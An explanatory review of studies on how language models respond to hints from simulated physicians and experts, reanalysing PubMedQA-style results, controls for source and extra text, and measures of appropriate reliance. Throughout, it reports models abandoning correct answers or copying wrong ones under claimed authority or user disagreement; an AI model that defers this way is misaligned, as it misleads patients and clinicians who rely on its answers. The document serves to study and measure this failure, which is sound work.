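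Mistral did the reverse in scenario 1, scoring 43% when the physician was always right and 95% when the physician was always wrong. Judgement can't easily explain this, because a model that judged the abstracts itself would score about 84% either way. But a model that reversed the physician's answer 52% of the time, and otherwise answered on its own, would score 40% and 92%. Mistral did better with the physician who was always wrong in all four scenarios.

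Meditron must have learned this behavior at least partly from the worked examples, because their order affected the results so much. It scored 22% with correct labels in scenario 1 and 97% in scenario 2, on the same questions with the same hints. The order mattered very little in the baseline, where Meditron's accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%. So the order of the physician's right and wrong answers changed the results, not the order of the abstracts. Sayin and colleagues suggest that Meditron gives most weight to the last examples in the prompt.

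Meditron's results in scenario 3 show why the baseline is also needed. It scored 85% without a physician's label, but only 54% with correct labels and 51% with wrong ones. The hinted prompts badly disrupted its answers, and it followed the physician about as often as it contradicted them. The estimated copying rate is only 3%, so without the baseline, Meditron could be mistaken for a weak model that ignores physicians.

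### From 38% to 74%

The paper's abstract reports that when the physician is right 38% of the time, Mistral can raise accuracy to as much as 74%. The figures are correct, but they come from the always-no run, in which the physician answers "no" to every question. The 38% is therefore the share of questions whose correct answer is "no", not a measure of diagnostic skill. Always answering "yes" would have scored 62%.

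Mistral's own baseline was 84% in every scenario. Adding this physician lowered it by 10 points, to 74%, in two scenarios and by about 20 points in the other two. Mistral also did not become better at telling the cases apart while shifting its threshold. In both of the 74% scenarios, its *J* was at most about 0.5, compared with at least 0.57 without a physician.

The 64% in scenario 1 is even less impressive than it looks. Mistral scored 95% when the labels were wrong, so it must have answered "yes" to nearly all the yes-cases when the physician said "no". Those answers account for almost all of the 64%. Mistral also answered "yes" to roughly 80% or more of the no-cases, even though the physician's label was right. It was close to always answering "yes", which would correct every mistake of a physician who always says "no".

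The comparison with 38% answers Sayin and colleagues' question, because a model that deferred completely would also have scored 38%. But anyone deciding whether to show Mistral the physician's answer needs the comparison with 84%. In the table above, all 24 results with a constant hint are below the same model's baseline.

### Physicians who give reasons

In a second set of runs, the physician also explained the answer, using arguments that Sayin and colleagues had GPT-4 write for the correct and incorrect answers. The always-yes physician gave the argument for the correct answer on yes-cases and the argument for the incorrect answer on no-cases, so the identity should hold here too.

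| Scenario | Model | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Always-yes | Always-no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meditron | 46 | 99 | 39 | 62 | +44 |
| 1 | Llama2 | 97 | 0 | 61 | 38 | −2 |
| 1 | Mistral | 96 | 56 | 72 | 78 | +2 |
| 2 | Meditron | 89 | 30 | 79 | 37 | +3 |
| 2 | Llama2 | 99 | 0 | 62 | 37 | 0 |
| 2 | Mistral | 95 | 50 | 69 | 76 | 0 |
| 3 | Meditron | 2 | 93 | 40 | 63 | −8 |
| 3 | Llama2 | 99 | 2 | 63 | 39 | −1 |
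| 3 | Mistral | 87 | 60 | 69 | 86 | −8 |
| 4 | Meditron | 100 | 4 | 63 | 39 | +2 |
| 4 | Llama2 | 98 | 5 | 62 | 41 | 0 |
| 4 | Mistral | 95 | 51 | 69 | 79 | −2 |

Llama2 now copied the physician almost perfectly in every scenario. Its scores in the constant runs were close to 62% and 38%, which are the scores of a model that never disagrees. Sayin and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, and the figures support that description.

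Mistral stopped contradicting physicians who were right but still rejected about half of the wrong answers. Sayin and colleagues call it the most robust of the three models and take its results as a sign that it can correct a physician who argues for a wrong answer.

Another possible explanation is that the wording of the wrong arguments may have revealed that they were wrong. The sample incorrect argument that GPT-4 was given to imitate includes the phrases "for the sake of argument" and "while not supported by the data". In the worked examples, both wrong physicians make similar concessions, and the two right ones do not. A model could therefore learn to reject any physician who admits that the data are against them, without using the abstract. Meditron's explanation of a wrong answer about veins under the tongue and high blood pressure included "while not supported by the data", probably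 copied from the physician. The arguments are public, so it would be easy to count how many of the 445 wrong ones contain such phrases and to rerun Mistral without them.

### The rows that do not balance

Rounding four accuracies to whole numbers can produce a gap of up to 2 points. Eight of the twelve rows above have gaps within that range, but four exceed it, including Meditron in scenario 1, where the gap is 44 points (46 + 99 versus 39 + 62).

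Meditron's 46% with correct labels is inconsistent with its other three scores, which imply about 2%. It scored 99% with wrong labels, so it answered nearly every no-case correctly when the physician said "yes" and nearly every yes-case correctly when the physician said "no". Those answers alone would give it about 38% in the always-yes run and 62% in the always-no run. It scored 39% and 62%, so it got almost nothing else right in either run. The other answers in those two runs, for yes-cases labeled "yes" and no-cases labeled "no", are the same ones that make up the correct-label run.

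In scenario 3, Meditron's constant runs gave almost the same results and its correct-label score was indeed 2%, so the 46% is the most likely mistake. But the row's figures would also be consistent if the always-yes score were 83% or the wrong-label score were 55%, so the arithmetic alone can't show which figure is wrong.

Mistral's row in scenario 3 is harder to correct. It would balance if the correct-label score were 95% instead of 87%, or if the always-no score were 78% instead of 86%. Either change would match Mistral's results in the other scenarios. Which one is right matters because 86% is the only constant-hint result in either table that beats the model's baseline.

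A break can come from a difference between the runs or from a miscopied figure, and it is impossible to tell which from the arithmetic. In the study's published code, unitn-sml's *physician-medLLM-interaction*, each of these conditions has its own Python file, and users have to select the scenario by hand inside it. Someone could easily run one file with the wrong scenario, but that would not explain Meditron's 46%, because Meditron's correct-label scores in the other scenarios were 89%, 2% and 100%.

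The prompts with explanations also asked for answers in a structured data format. If a model often got the format wrong and the software excluded those answers, each accuracy would be calculated on a different set of questions and the identity would not hold. Randomness in the answers could explain the smaller gaps but not the 44-point gap, since 445 coin tosses per run would typically produce a gap of about 5 points.

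A row that satisfies the identity can still be wrong, since the identity would hold if the software misread the same answers in the same way in all four runs. Much of the interpretation also stands when a row breaks the identity. Whichever figure is wrong, Meditron clearly contradicted the physician in scenario 1, and Sayin and colleagues describe it as having learned to do so. The first version of the paper, from March 2024, contains the same accuracies, so the revision did not correct the inconsistencies.

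### Physicians who are usually right

No real physician is always right or always wrong. In a third set of runs, the simulated physician gave a bare "yes" or "no" that was correct with a probability of 70%, 75% and so on up to 95%. This looks like the most realistic test of the three, but we can predict its results almost exactly from the first table. If the physician is right with probability *p* and the mistakes fall at random,

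accuracy = *p* × accuracy(correct) + (1 − *p*) × accuracy(wrong).

For Llama2 in scenario 2, with a physician who is right 70% of the time, this gives 0.70 × 96 + 0.30 × 14 = 71.4%. Sayin and colleagues reported 71%.

| Physician's accuracy | Llama2, scenario 2: predicted | Reported | Mistral, scenario 1: predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.4 | 71 | 58.6 | 58 |
| 75% | 75.5 | 75 | 56.0 | 58 |
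| 80% | 79.6 | 80 | 53.4 | 55 |
| 85% | 83.7 | 84 | 50.8 | 52 |
| 90% | 87.8 | 87 | 48.2 | 49 |
| 95% | 91.9 | 92 | 45.6 | 46 |

Across all 72 results, the prediction is off by 0.8 points on average and by 3.6 at most. The third set of runs is therefore a useful check on the first but adds almost no new information about the models.

Mistral performed worse as the physician became more accurate. Sayin and colleagues describe its performance here as poor and notably influenced by the physician, although they had praised its accuracy when the physician always said "no". Both results come from Mistral's habit of contradicting the physician, which helps when the physician is usually wrong and hurts when the physician is usually right.

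Sayin and colleagues also asked whether a model that sees the physician's answer can outperform both the physician and itself working alone. It never did in these runs, which follows from the formula. In scenario 2, Llama2 beats the 81% it scores alone only if the physician is right more than about 82% of the time, but it beats the physician only if the physician is right less than about 78% of the time, so it can't beat both.

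They did not repeat this test with explanations, but the same formula predicts a better result for Mistral with them. If the physician is right 85% of the time, it predicts 90% accuracy in scenario 1 and 88% in scenarios 2 and 4, all above both the physician's accuracy and Mistral's baseline of 84%. (In scenario 3, one of the rows that do not balance, it predicts 83%.) I would not expect real physicians to produce this gain if it depends on wrong arguments that contain admissions of their own weakness. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be random, since physicians probably err more on hard cases, where the model needs the most help.

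### What Sayin and colleagues concluded, and what came next

The study's main conclusion was that prompt design strongly affects whether a model corrects a physician, and the scenarios support this well. There is much weaker evidence for its other conclusion, that models can correct wrong answers when given suitable instructions and examples, because the scenarios where the model corrected the most wrong answers tended to be those where it also rejected the most right ones.

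The researchers acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote the physicians' arguments, and they called for experiments with real physicians to confirm the results. They also said that they were drawing attention to problems with open models, not offering solutions.

The study's results for larger models deserve little weight. Sayin and colleagues repeated the variable-accuracy runs with versions of the models ten times as large, got worse scores, and inferred that larger models are not necessarily better. But the three large models scored within a point of each other in every condition, with identical baselines of 61%, 63%, 56% and 49% in the four scenarios. Separate models are unlikely to agree so closely unless the runs shared some fault. Sayin and colleagues noticed the pattern and said that it needed investigation.

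The group's next study, *MedSyn* (Sayin, Baris Schlicht and colleagues, 2025), replaced fixed hints with a discussion between two language models, one acting as chief physician and the other as assistant. The physician saw only the patient's main complaint, while the assistant saw the full clinical note. The study compared this physician with one that had the complaint but no assistant. A discussion is closer to a real consultation than a fixed hint is, but the comparison can't separate the effect of good advice from the effect of access to the note, and neither set-up controls whether the advice is right.

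Other researchers have used both correct and wrong hints. Lopez and colleagues also gave their models poor-quality advice from a clinician, and ran every case 20 times in each condition. *Check My Work?* (2025) uses 14,042 multiple-choice questions to compare suggestions from a simulated student with a control that mentions no answer.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) comes closest to the yes/no design. Models judged statements as true, false or "uncertain", first with no opinion from the user and then with a correct or an incorrect one. If each statement came with both opinions in the same wording, sorting the existing answers by whether the user called the statement true or false would give the always-yes and always-no results without another run.

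## Is it the expert, the label or the extra text that moves the answer?

Adding "the physician says yes" to a prompt makes it longer, supplies an answer and attributes that answer to someone with authority. If the model has already answered, the addition also makes it consider the question again. Any of these changes could alter the model's answer, but a comparison with the no-hint baseline measures only their combined effect. Sayin and colleagues made only that comparison. Llama2 followed their physician on most questions, but it might have followed the same "yes" or "no" from anyone else, or with no source given.

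Researchers can separate these effects with two controls. A *placebo prompt* adds text of similar form that contains no usable answer. An *unattributed hint* gives an answer without naming its source.

### Building up to the expert

Hu and Qu (2026) used both controls in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science, popular misconceptions and logic puzzles. They asked each model every question and recorded the option it gave the highest probability. They then added that answer and a block of new text to the prompt, asked again, and recorded the top option again. They did not sample answers at random, so any change came from what they had added.

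When the new text asserted a wrong answer, it named the wrong option the model had rated most probable. The *harmful revision rate* is the share of initially correct answers that were wrong on the second reading.

| Text added before the second reading | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check the answer | 10.3% |
| Six reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully" | 19.7% |
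| "The answer is" followed by an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no source | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from "a panel of expert professors" | 79.4% |

A second look alone overturned 10.3% of correct answers. With the six reminders, the rate was 9.4 points higher, which is an estimate of the effect of extra text. Asserting a wrong answer instead of giving reminders added 46.8 points, and crediting that answer to the expert panel added another 12.9. A wrong answer with no source therefore overturned about five-sixths as many correct answers as one credited to the experts.

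The invalid option tests whether any repeated sentence beginning "The answer is" would confuse a small model, whatever came next, which the reminders cannot test. When the options were A to D and the text gave "(E)" as the answer, harmful revision was only 15.2%, so the form of a hint does little damage by itself. The result doesn't show whether the models recognised E as invalid, because Hu and Qu counted only the probabilities of the real options and a preference for E would not have been recorded.

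Reminders are an imperfect placebo, because "Please review the question carefully" may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Hu and Qu also ran a closer control in the same experiment, replacing the wrong answer in the texts with the correct one. The models abandoned 25.7% of the answers they had already got right, even though the text agreed with those answers. Six identical lines evidently led these models to change their answers whatever the lines said.

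The two texts differ only in the option they name, so the difference between their rates is the effect of naming a wrong answer instead of the right one. Without a source, this effect is 40.8 points (66.5 − 25.7). With the expert panel, the models abandoned 15.7% of their correct answers when the experts agreed with them, so the effect is 63.7 points (79.4 − 15.7). By this measure the experts add 22.9 points, nearly twice the 12.9 that Hu and Qu report. Most of the effect still occurs without an expert, but the experts' share rises from about a sixth to over a third.

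### The same pull towards right answers

Hints can also correct mistakes. The *beneficial revision rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. When the text gave the correct answer, this rate was 63.1% with no source and 78.4% with the expert panel, compared with 7.6% for the request to double-check and 9.6% for the reminders.

These rates are close to the harmful ones, 66.5% and 79.4%. The models moved towards an asserted answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, which suggests they were not relying on it selectively. The two sets of rates come from different questions, but that makes the result look worse, since one would expect a model to hold more firmly to answers it had got right.

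Equal rates do not mean that the gains and losses cancel out. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give the arithmetic for yes/no questions and a source that always disagrees with the model. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *b* its beneficial revision rate and *h* its harmful revision rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*.

In one of their tests, GPT-4o-mini initially answered 91.8% of questions correctly. After an expert disagreed and gave an argument, it corrected 70.0% of its mistakes but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers. The corrections raised accuracy by 5.7 points and the abandoned answers lowered it by 25.4, for a net drop of 19.7 points. To keep its accuracy unchanged, GPT-4o-mini would have had to correct wrong answers at about 11 times the rate at which it abandoned correct ones (*a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is its initial accuracy).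 The actual ratio was 2.5.

### What makes a source persuasive

Hu and Qu's expert panel combined the tag "Expert" on each line with an opening sentence about a panel of professors. To separate their effects, they added only the tag to the unattributed lines. On questions where the model initially gave its answer a probability below 90%, the tag raised the rate of harmful revision by 1.9 points and the opening sentence raised it by a further 8.8. Neither effect was consistent across the 41 combinations of model and dataset. The tag raised the rate in 13 of them and the opening sentence in 23.

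Attributing a hint to an ordinary source can even weaken it, as the 57.4% for numbered people shows. The "expert effect" is therefore larger relative to ordinary people (22.0 points) than relative to no source (12.9 points). The comparison with ordinary people is the better test of authority, because the comparison with no source also includes the effect of having a speaker.

Hu and Qu also varied a short description of where the lines came from, using two of the models and two of the datasets. The harmful revision rate was 97.0% with no description, 91.5% for "a person", 98.7% for "an expert" and 98.9% for "a retrieved reference". The rate fell to 52.0% when the prompt called the same lines an unrelated random string, so the models did use the description, but they still abandoned about half of their correct answers.

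The line didn't need to be repeated either. With the same two models and datasets, a single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, six copies overturned 74.7%, and one named speaker overturned 51.3%. Studies that use one line from one physician, such as Sayin and colleagues', therefore need an unattributed control as much as studies of group pressure do.

The results are less clear without answer options. Hu and Qu hid the options and had another model judge whether the free-text answers were right. The unattributed hint overturned 75.4% of correct answers, and attributing it to experts added only 2.1 points. But the unattributed hint overturned only 26.5 points more than a plain request to double-check. That request must have overturned about 49% of correct answers, so much of the hint's apparent effect in this test was ordinary instability.

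### Larger models and weaker sources

All six of Hu and Qu's models are small and date from 2024. Larger and newer models seem to give much less weight to weak sources, so authority would explain more of the change in their answers.

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages. They added one sentence asserting a wrong option, and kept that option fixed while changing who was said to have chosen it. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that switched to that option.

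| Who chose the wrong option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| Most people who saw the question | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| A subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly all of the expert's influence disappeared when the same answer came from another AI. Ravikiran and Vohra did not test an unattributed hint, which might have had more influence, because a weak source may make a hint less persuasive than no source. They did include a placebo sentence, "This question was selected from an evaluation set", which left accuracy near 50%. But they did not report how often it moved models to the wrong option that the other sentences named, so the smallest figures in the table have no baseline.

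Tang and Lin found a much smaller effect of expertise. Their questions came with research abstracts, some from PubMedQA, or contract excerpts that contained the evidence needed to answer them. A second AI assistant then disagreed with the model, and the prompt either called that assistant a specialist or didn't describe it. In the best-controlled comparison, both versions gave the same two-sentence argument, so only the description of the source differed. Calling the assistant a specialist raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points.

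The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of this difference. Ravikiran and Vohra's models answered about half of the questions correctly, with no evidence in the prompt and no written reasoning. Anyone in that position has good reason to defer to an expert. Tang and Lin's models mostly started above 80% accuracy and could check the text in the prompt. Ravikiran and Vohra's models also switched more often on harder questions. On the English questions, pooled across four sources that named a wrong option, they switched to that option 6.6% of the time when the question was easy for the other models and 27.8% when it was hard.

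Tang and Lin also had problems with placebo text. Their main experiment used filler to make the prompts similar in length, but some of it was an instruction ("Take a moment to consider the excerpt before responding") and the amount differed between conditions. They removed all the filler for the comparison above. In another test, they replaced the expert description with an irrelevant one of similar length, an assistant "queried in a separate session earlier today". GPT-5.6-terra still changed its answer 3.6 points more often with the expert description. An irrelevant description like this is a better placebo for authority than extra reminders, because it keeps a source and removes only the expertise.

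### Medical students and specialists

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) varied a clinician's rank on 308 five-option questions similar to those in US medical licensing exams. The models received the case and one added sentence, which said that a medical student, resident, attending physician or domain specialist had diagnosed the case and selected a given option. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when that option was correct.

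| Model | Medical student | Resident | Attending physician | Domain specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.2 | −2.6 | +1.9 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | +0.6 | +2.6 | +5.8 | +5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −4.2 | +2.3 | +4.9 | +8.8 |

Without a clinician in the prompt, the models scored 71.4%, 75.0% and 80.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's scores differed by 13 points between student and specialist. The answer in the prompt and the rest of the sentence were the same for every rank, so this difference comes from the title, apart from any randomness in its answers. Qwen3.7-plus was much less sensitive to rank.

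The negative figures are surprising because the models did worse after receiving the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly rate their own ability above junior clinicians'. That could explain why a model ignores a student, but not why it becomes less accurate. Perhaps the models treat a student's answer as a likely mistake, as it often is in teaching material. The effect is also small, at 4.2 points, or 13 questions.

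The specialist's wrong answers also swayed the models more than the student's did. GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer as the specialist 16.7% of the time and the same one as the student 5.9% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 14.9% and 5.6%. Some of these matches were not copied, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong option on its own. Without a clinician, GPT-4o got 28.6% of the questions wrong, or about 7% for each of the four wrong options. The specialist therefore added about 10 points, and the student added none. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 5 gives about 10 points for the specialist and 1 for the student.

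Zhu and colleagues then replaced rank with a track record. They stated in the prompt how many of nine earlier cases the physician and the model had each diagnosed correctly, although the conversation contained no such cases. When the physician had supposedly been right nine times and the model never, a correct answer from the physician raised accuracy by 16.6 points for GPT-4o, 6.8 for Qwen3.7-plus and 12.7 for Claude Sonnet 5. When the records were reversed, a correct answer from the physician lowered accuracy by 14.3, 8.1 and 3.6 points.

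These figures overstate the effect of the physician's track record, because the model's track record always changed with it. Being told "Your diagnosis was incorrect in all 9 cases" could lead a model to abandon its answer no matter who disagrees. Separating the two effects would require varying one track record while holding the other fixed.

This behaviour is also hard to call a fault, since a physician with such a record gives a reason to doubt whatever answer they choose. GPT-4o took the record into account in this way, unlike Guo and colleagues' small models. Other models also vary widely in how they respond to a stated record. When Ravikiran and Vohra described a source as correct 90% of the time instead of 20%, the rate at which Gemma-4-31B adopted the source's wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while the rate for Qwen3-32B stayed between 25% and 29%.

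### Reasons outweigh rank

Experts usually give reasons, which may also affect the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues tested reasons and professional authority separately and together. They let GPT-4o answer first, then sent it a message such as "You are wrong. I think the correct answer is B."

| What the message contained | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 1.2% | 19.6% |
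| An answer and professional authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An answer and an explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| An answer, authority and an explanation | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The first row is close to an unattributed hint, although the "I" makes the user its source. It overturned 1.2% of GPT-4o's correct answers, whereas Hu and Qu's unattributed lines overturned 66.5% of the small models' correct answers. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but researchers clearly can't treat Hu and Qu's figure as a constant to subtract from results for other models.

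The table also shows that the size of authority's effect depends on whether there is an explanation and on how the effect is measured. Authority overturned 2.6 more correct answers per hundred without an explanation and 7.5 more with one. In odds, however, the effect was larger without an explanation, where authority more than tripled the odds of abandoning a correct answer, than with one, where it raised them by only about 40%. A study that adds authority and explanation in one fixed order will miss this, so it is better to test every combination.

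GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues gave it the case, told it that a wrong option was correct, and asked for a detailed justification. The explanations for the correct answers came from the dataset. GPT-4o accepted 93.5% of the genuine explanations and 31.2% of the fabricated ones. This gap may overstate how well it distinguished between them, because the genuine explanations had different authors, who knew the correct answer, and GPT-4o received them only on questions it had got wrong. The first row shows that it was already more willing to change those answers. Having GPT-4o write the explanations for the correct answers too would remove the difference in authorship.

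Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found that false evidence can instead make models less likely to accept a user's false claim. They tested every combination of four user roles and three levels of evidence on five open models, with 500 medical questions and 1.2 million trials. When a user challenged a correct answer without evidence, the models gave in 8.7% of the time. The rate fell to 6.6% when the user also cited a fabricated article, and to 5.7% with an appeal to expert consensus and fabricated guidelines. But when the false claim came with the original question, the same additions raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%.

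A difference between the two kinds of support could explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results. In its fabricated explanations, GPT-4o argued from the details of the case. The users in Ping and colleagues' study cited a source for a false claim without giving the source's reasoning, so the models could evaluate little besides the source's credibility. The wording of the challenge also changed with the evidence, from "I don't think that's right" to "I have to strongly disagree", which may have affected the result.

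Ping and colleagues' design separates the effect of role from that of evidence better than it separates authority from wording. In follow-up challenges, the odds that a model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. But the physician's claim began "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that" and the layperson's began "I read online that", so the claims also differed in confidence and source. Medical students were more persuasive than nurses here, although they had the least influence in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Ping and colleagues also included no placebo and no unattributed claim, so their results cannot show how often models would have given in to the false claim with no role attached.

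### Authority without an answer

Researchers can also keep the source in the prompt but remove its answer. After GPT-4o had answered correctly, Zhu and colleagues told it either just that others disagreed, or also which wrong option they believed was correct.

| Who disagrees with GPT-4o | No alternative given | Wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 22.0% |
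| The hospital's review committee | 29.6% | 24.1% |

The committee overturned more correct answers when it named no alternative than when it named one, so its disagreement alone was enough to change them. Three physicians had about twice as much influence when they named an option as when they did not. Leaving out the alternative would not work as a control in a yes/no task, because telling a model that its "yes" is wrong also tells it that the answer is "no".

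A user who claims expertise can even sway the model less than one who simply disagrees. Zhu and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same challenge ten times in a row. The model changed a correct answer at least once in 22.7% of cases when the user simply disagreed, compared with 9.7% when the user claimed to be a physician and 8.3% when the user claimed to be a senior physician. Most of the changes under simple disagreement were brief, and the messages differed in more than the claimed rank, so the gap may reflect phrasing more than rank.

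The model's own earlier answer is also labeled by source. On 92 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, it accepted the correct answer 19.6% of the time when a physician challenged it directly. When Zhu and colleagues presented the two answers without saying whose they were, it chose the correct one 34.8% of the time. Experiments with two readings, such as Hu and Qu's, also show the model its first answer, so their results depend partly on how strongly it tends to keep that answer.

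### Why did source labels barely affect judgements of fallacies?

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that source labels strongly affected people but had little effect on language models. The study used comments on 48 news articles, and some comments contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Readers were told that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or were told nothing about the author. They then rated how logical each comment was, from 1 to 5.

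The 505 human participants rated fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label and 3.35 when the label was "human". GPT-5.2 rated them 2.72 and 2.83, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.33 and 2.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.20 and 2.22. For the models, no difference between any two labels was statistically significant, but labels had a small overall effect, mainly because all three rated comments somewhat lower when the label was "AI". For sound comments, the drop was 0.2 to 0.3 points.

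This result does not contradict the medical ones, because the label "written by a human" identifies the comment's author but not the rating the comment deserves, so the model has no answer to copy. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the stated answer accounted for most of the effect. The label also doesn't indicate expertise, and attributing hints to numbered people did not make them more persuasive in Hu and Qu's experiment either.

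The task may matter just as much. In Nahar and colleagues' task, the prompt contained the whole argument, and whether an argument is valid does not depend on who made it, so ignoring the source is right. In Zhu and colleagues' task, a specialist's opinion about a diagnosis is real evidence, especially for a model that would get a fifth or a quarter of the cases wrong, so ignoring the source is often a mistake. Nahar and colleagues limit their conclusion to judgements of fallacies, and point out that other researchers found that source labels had an effect when models rated how much they trusted a text.

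The outcomes also differ, since Nahar and colleagues averaged ratings while the medical studies counted changed answers. If a model slightly prefers option B to option C, a small influence can reverse its answer, but the same influence might change an average rating by only a tenth of a point. The models in the fallacy study also gave no first answer for anyone to dispute.

The fallacy study alone cannot show which of these differences matters most. Researchers could test this by adding a rating such as "this comment deserves a 5" to the same comments and attributing it to no one, to an ordinary reader or to a professor of logic. If the unattributed rating changed the models' answers, the missing assertion would explain most of Nahar and colleagues' result. If only the professor's rating changed them, the missing expertise would be the better explanation.

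## What would count as genuine improvement?

The controls above can show how much of a rise in accuracy comes from the expert's answer, its source or the extra text, but they don't establish what would count as better judgement. Four results would be good evidence of it, though each supports a different claim and can mislead in a different way.

| Result | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
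| *J* and *d′* rise in both the always-yes and the always-no run | The model gets more out of the case, since a constant hint carries no information about it | A plain reminder might have done the same, and *J* alone can rise because the threshold moved |
| The model follows right hints more often than wrong ones | The model can tell when to take advice | Wrong answers may turn right when the model simply answers again, or the wrong hints may be easy to spot |
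| Accuracy is above both the model's alone and a fallible expert's alone | The combination is worth using | A simulated expert's mistakes may be easier to catch than a real one's |
| The gain carries over to new cases given without labels | The model has learned something that it can use by itself | The new cases may overlap with the old ones |

A model can fail the constant-hint test and still use advice well. If each case appears in a separate prompt with a hint from a physician who is usually right, the model cannot detect that the hint is always "yes". It should therefore lean towards "yes" in every case, which will probably lower *J*. It is fairer to require that *d′* not fall, because leaning towards one answer should not make the model worse at distinguishing "yes" cases from "no" cases.

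### Taking good advice and refusing bad advice

People who get advice from an AI face the same problem as models that get advice from an expert. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a separate rate for each side of the problem. With a model as the one taking advice, the rates are:

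- The *acceptance rate*: among cases where the model was wrong at first and the expert was right, the share in which it switches to the expert's answer.
- The *resistance rate*: among cases where the model was right at first and the expert was wrong, the share in which it keeps its answer.

A model that always copies the advice has an acceptance rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%. One that ignores all advice has rates of 0% and 100%, and one that copies at random 40% of the time has rates of 40% and 60%. The two rates add up to 100% in all three cases, so selective reliance means a sum above 100%, and detecting it requires both rates.

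In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts and cites them, and could revise their own. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 (64.6%). These rates add up to 129%, and they would add up to 100% if the physicians had switched equally often whether CORA was right or wrong. The physicians were therefore clearly selective, though they still rejected more than a third of the corrections they needed.

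Physicians also rated whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they accepted 76.9% of right advice but resisted only 34.8% of wrong advice. When they thought none did, they accepted 34.0% of right advice and resisted 92.0% of wrong advice. Physicians were therefore more willing to follow CORA when its answer seemed supported, whether or not it was right. Apparent support was still a somewhat useful signal, because physicians saw it in 71% of the decisions where CORA could correct them and in 48% of those where it could mislead them. These figures rest on few cases (in 23 decisions, a wrong answer seemed supported), and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally.

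Explanations can produce the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples accepted right advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. If the study had reported only how often people accepted right advice, the examples would have looked like a success.

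Two studies from the previous section allow a rough comparison with models:

| Who received the advice | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, advised by CORA | 64.3% | 35.4% | 28.9 points |
| Six small open models, advised by an expert panel | 78.4% | 79.4% | −1.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, advised by a physician with no stated record | 32.2% | 1.6% | 30.6 points |

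The small models Hu and Qu tested were not selective at all. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 looks about as selective as the physicians, but the two model studies measured different things. Hu and Qu pushed the most tempting wrong option and counted any change from right to wrong. Zhu and colleagues took the first answer from a separate run that the model did not see. They averaged over all four wrong options, most of them presumably less tempting, and seem to have counted only switches to the option the physician named.

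This last difference matters a great deal. Without a physician's answer, Claude Sonnet 5 got 59 of the 308 questions wrong. When a physician gave it the right answer, it corrected 32.2% of these, or 19, but its accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, or 5 questions. So it must have got about 14 questions wrong that it had first got right, even though the physician had given the right answer. The most likely reason is that Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't always answer a question the same way twice.

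If so, and if the model's accuracy without a physician's hint is stable, then about 14 of the 59 wrong answers (24%) should also become right without a hint. The 14 new errors are spread over four wrong options, so about 1.4% of the initially right answers would move to any one option. Asking again without a hint might therefore produce rates of roughly 24% and 1.4%, which would account for most of the gap between 32.2% and 1.6%. A second run without a hint would test this directly.

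The evidence of selective reliance is better from the prompt in which Zhu and colleagues described the physician as having always been right and the model as having always been wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 then switched to the physician's answer 69.5% of the time when the physician was right and 11.1% of the time when the physician was wrong. When shown right answers, the model got 39 more questions correct overall and made 41 corrections, so unexplained switching can account for little of the gain.

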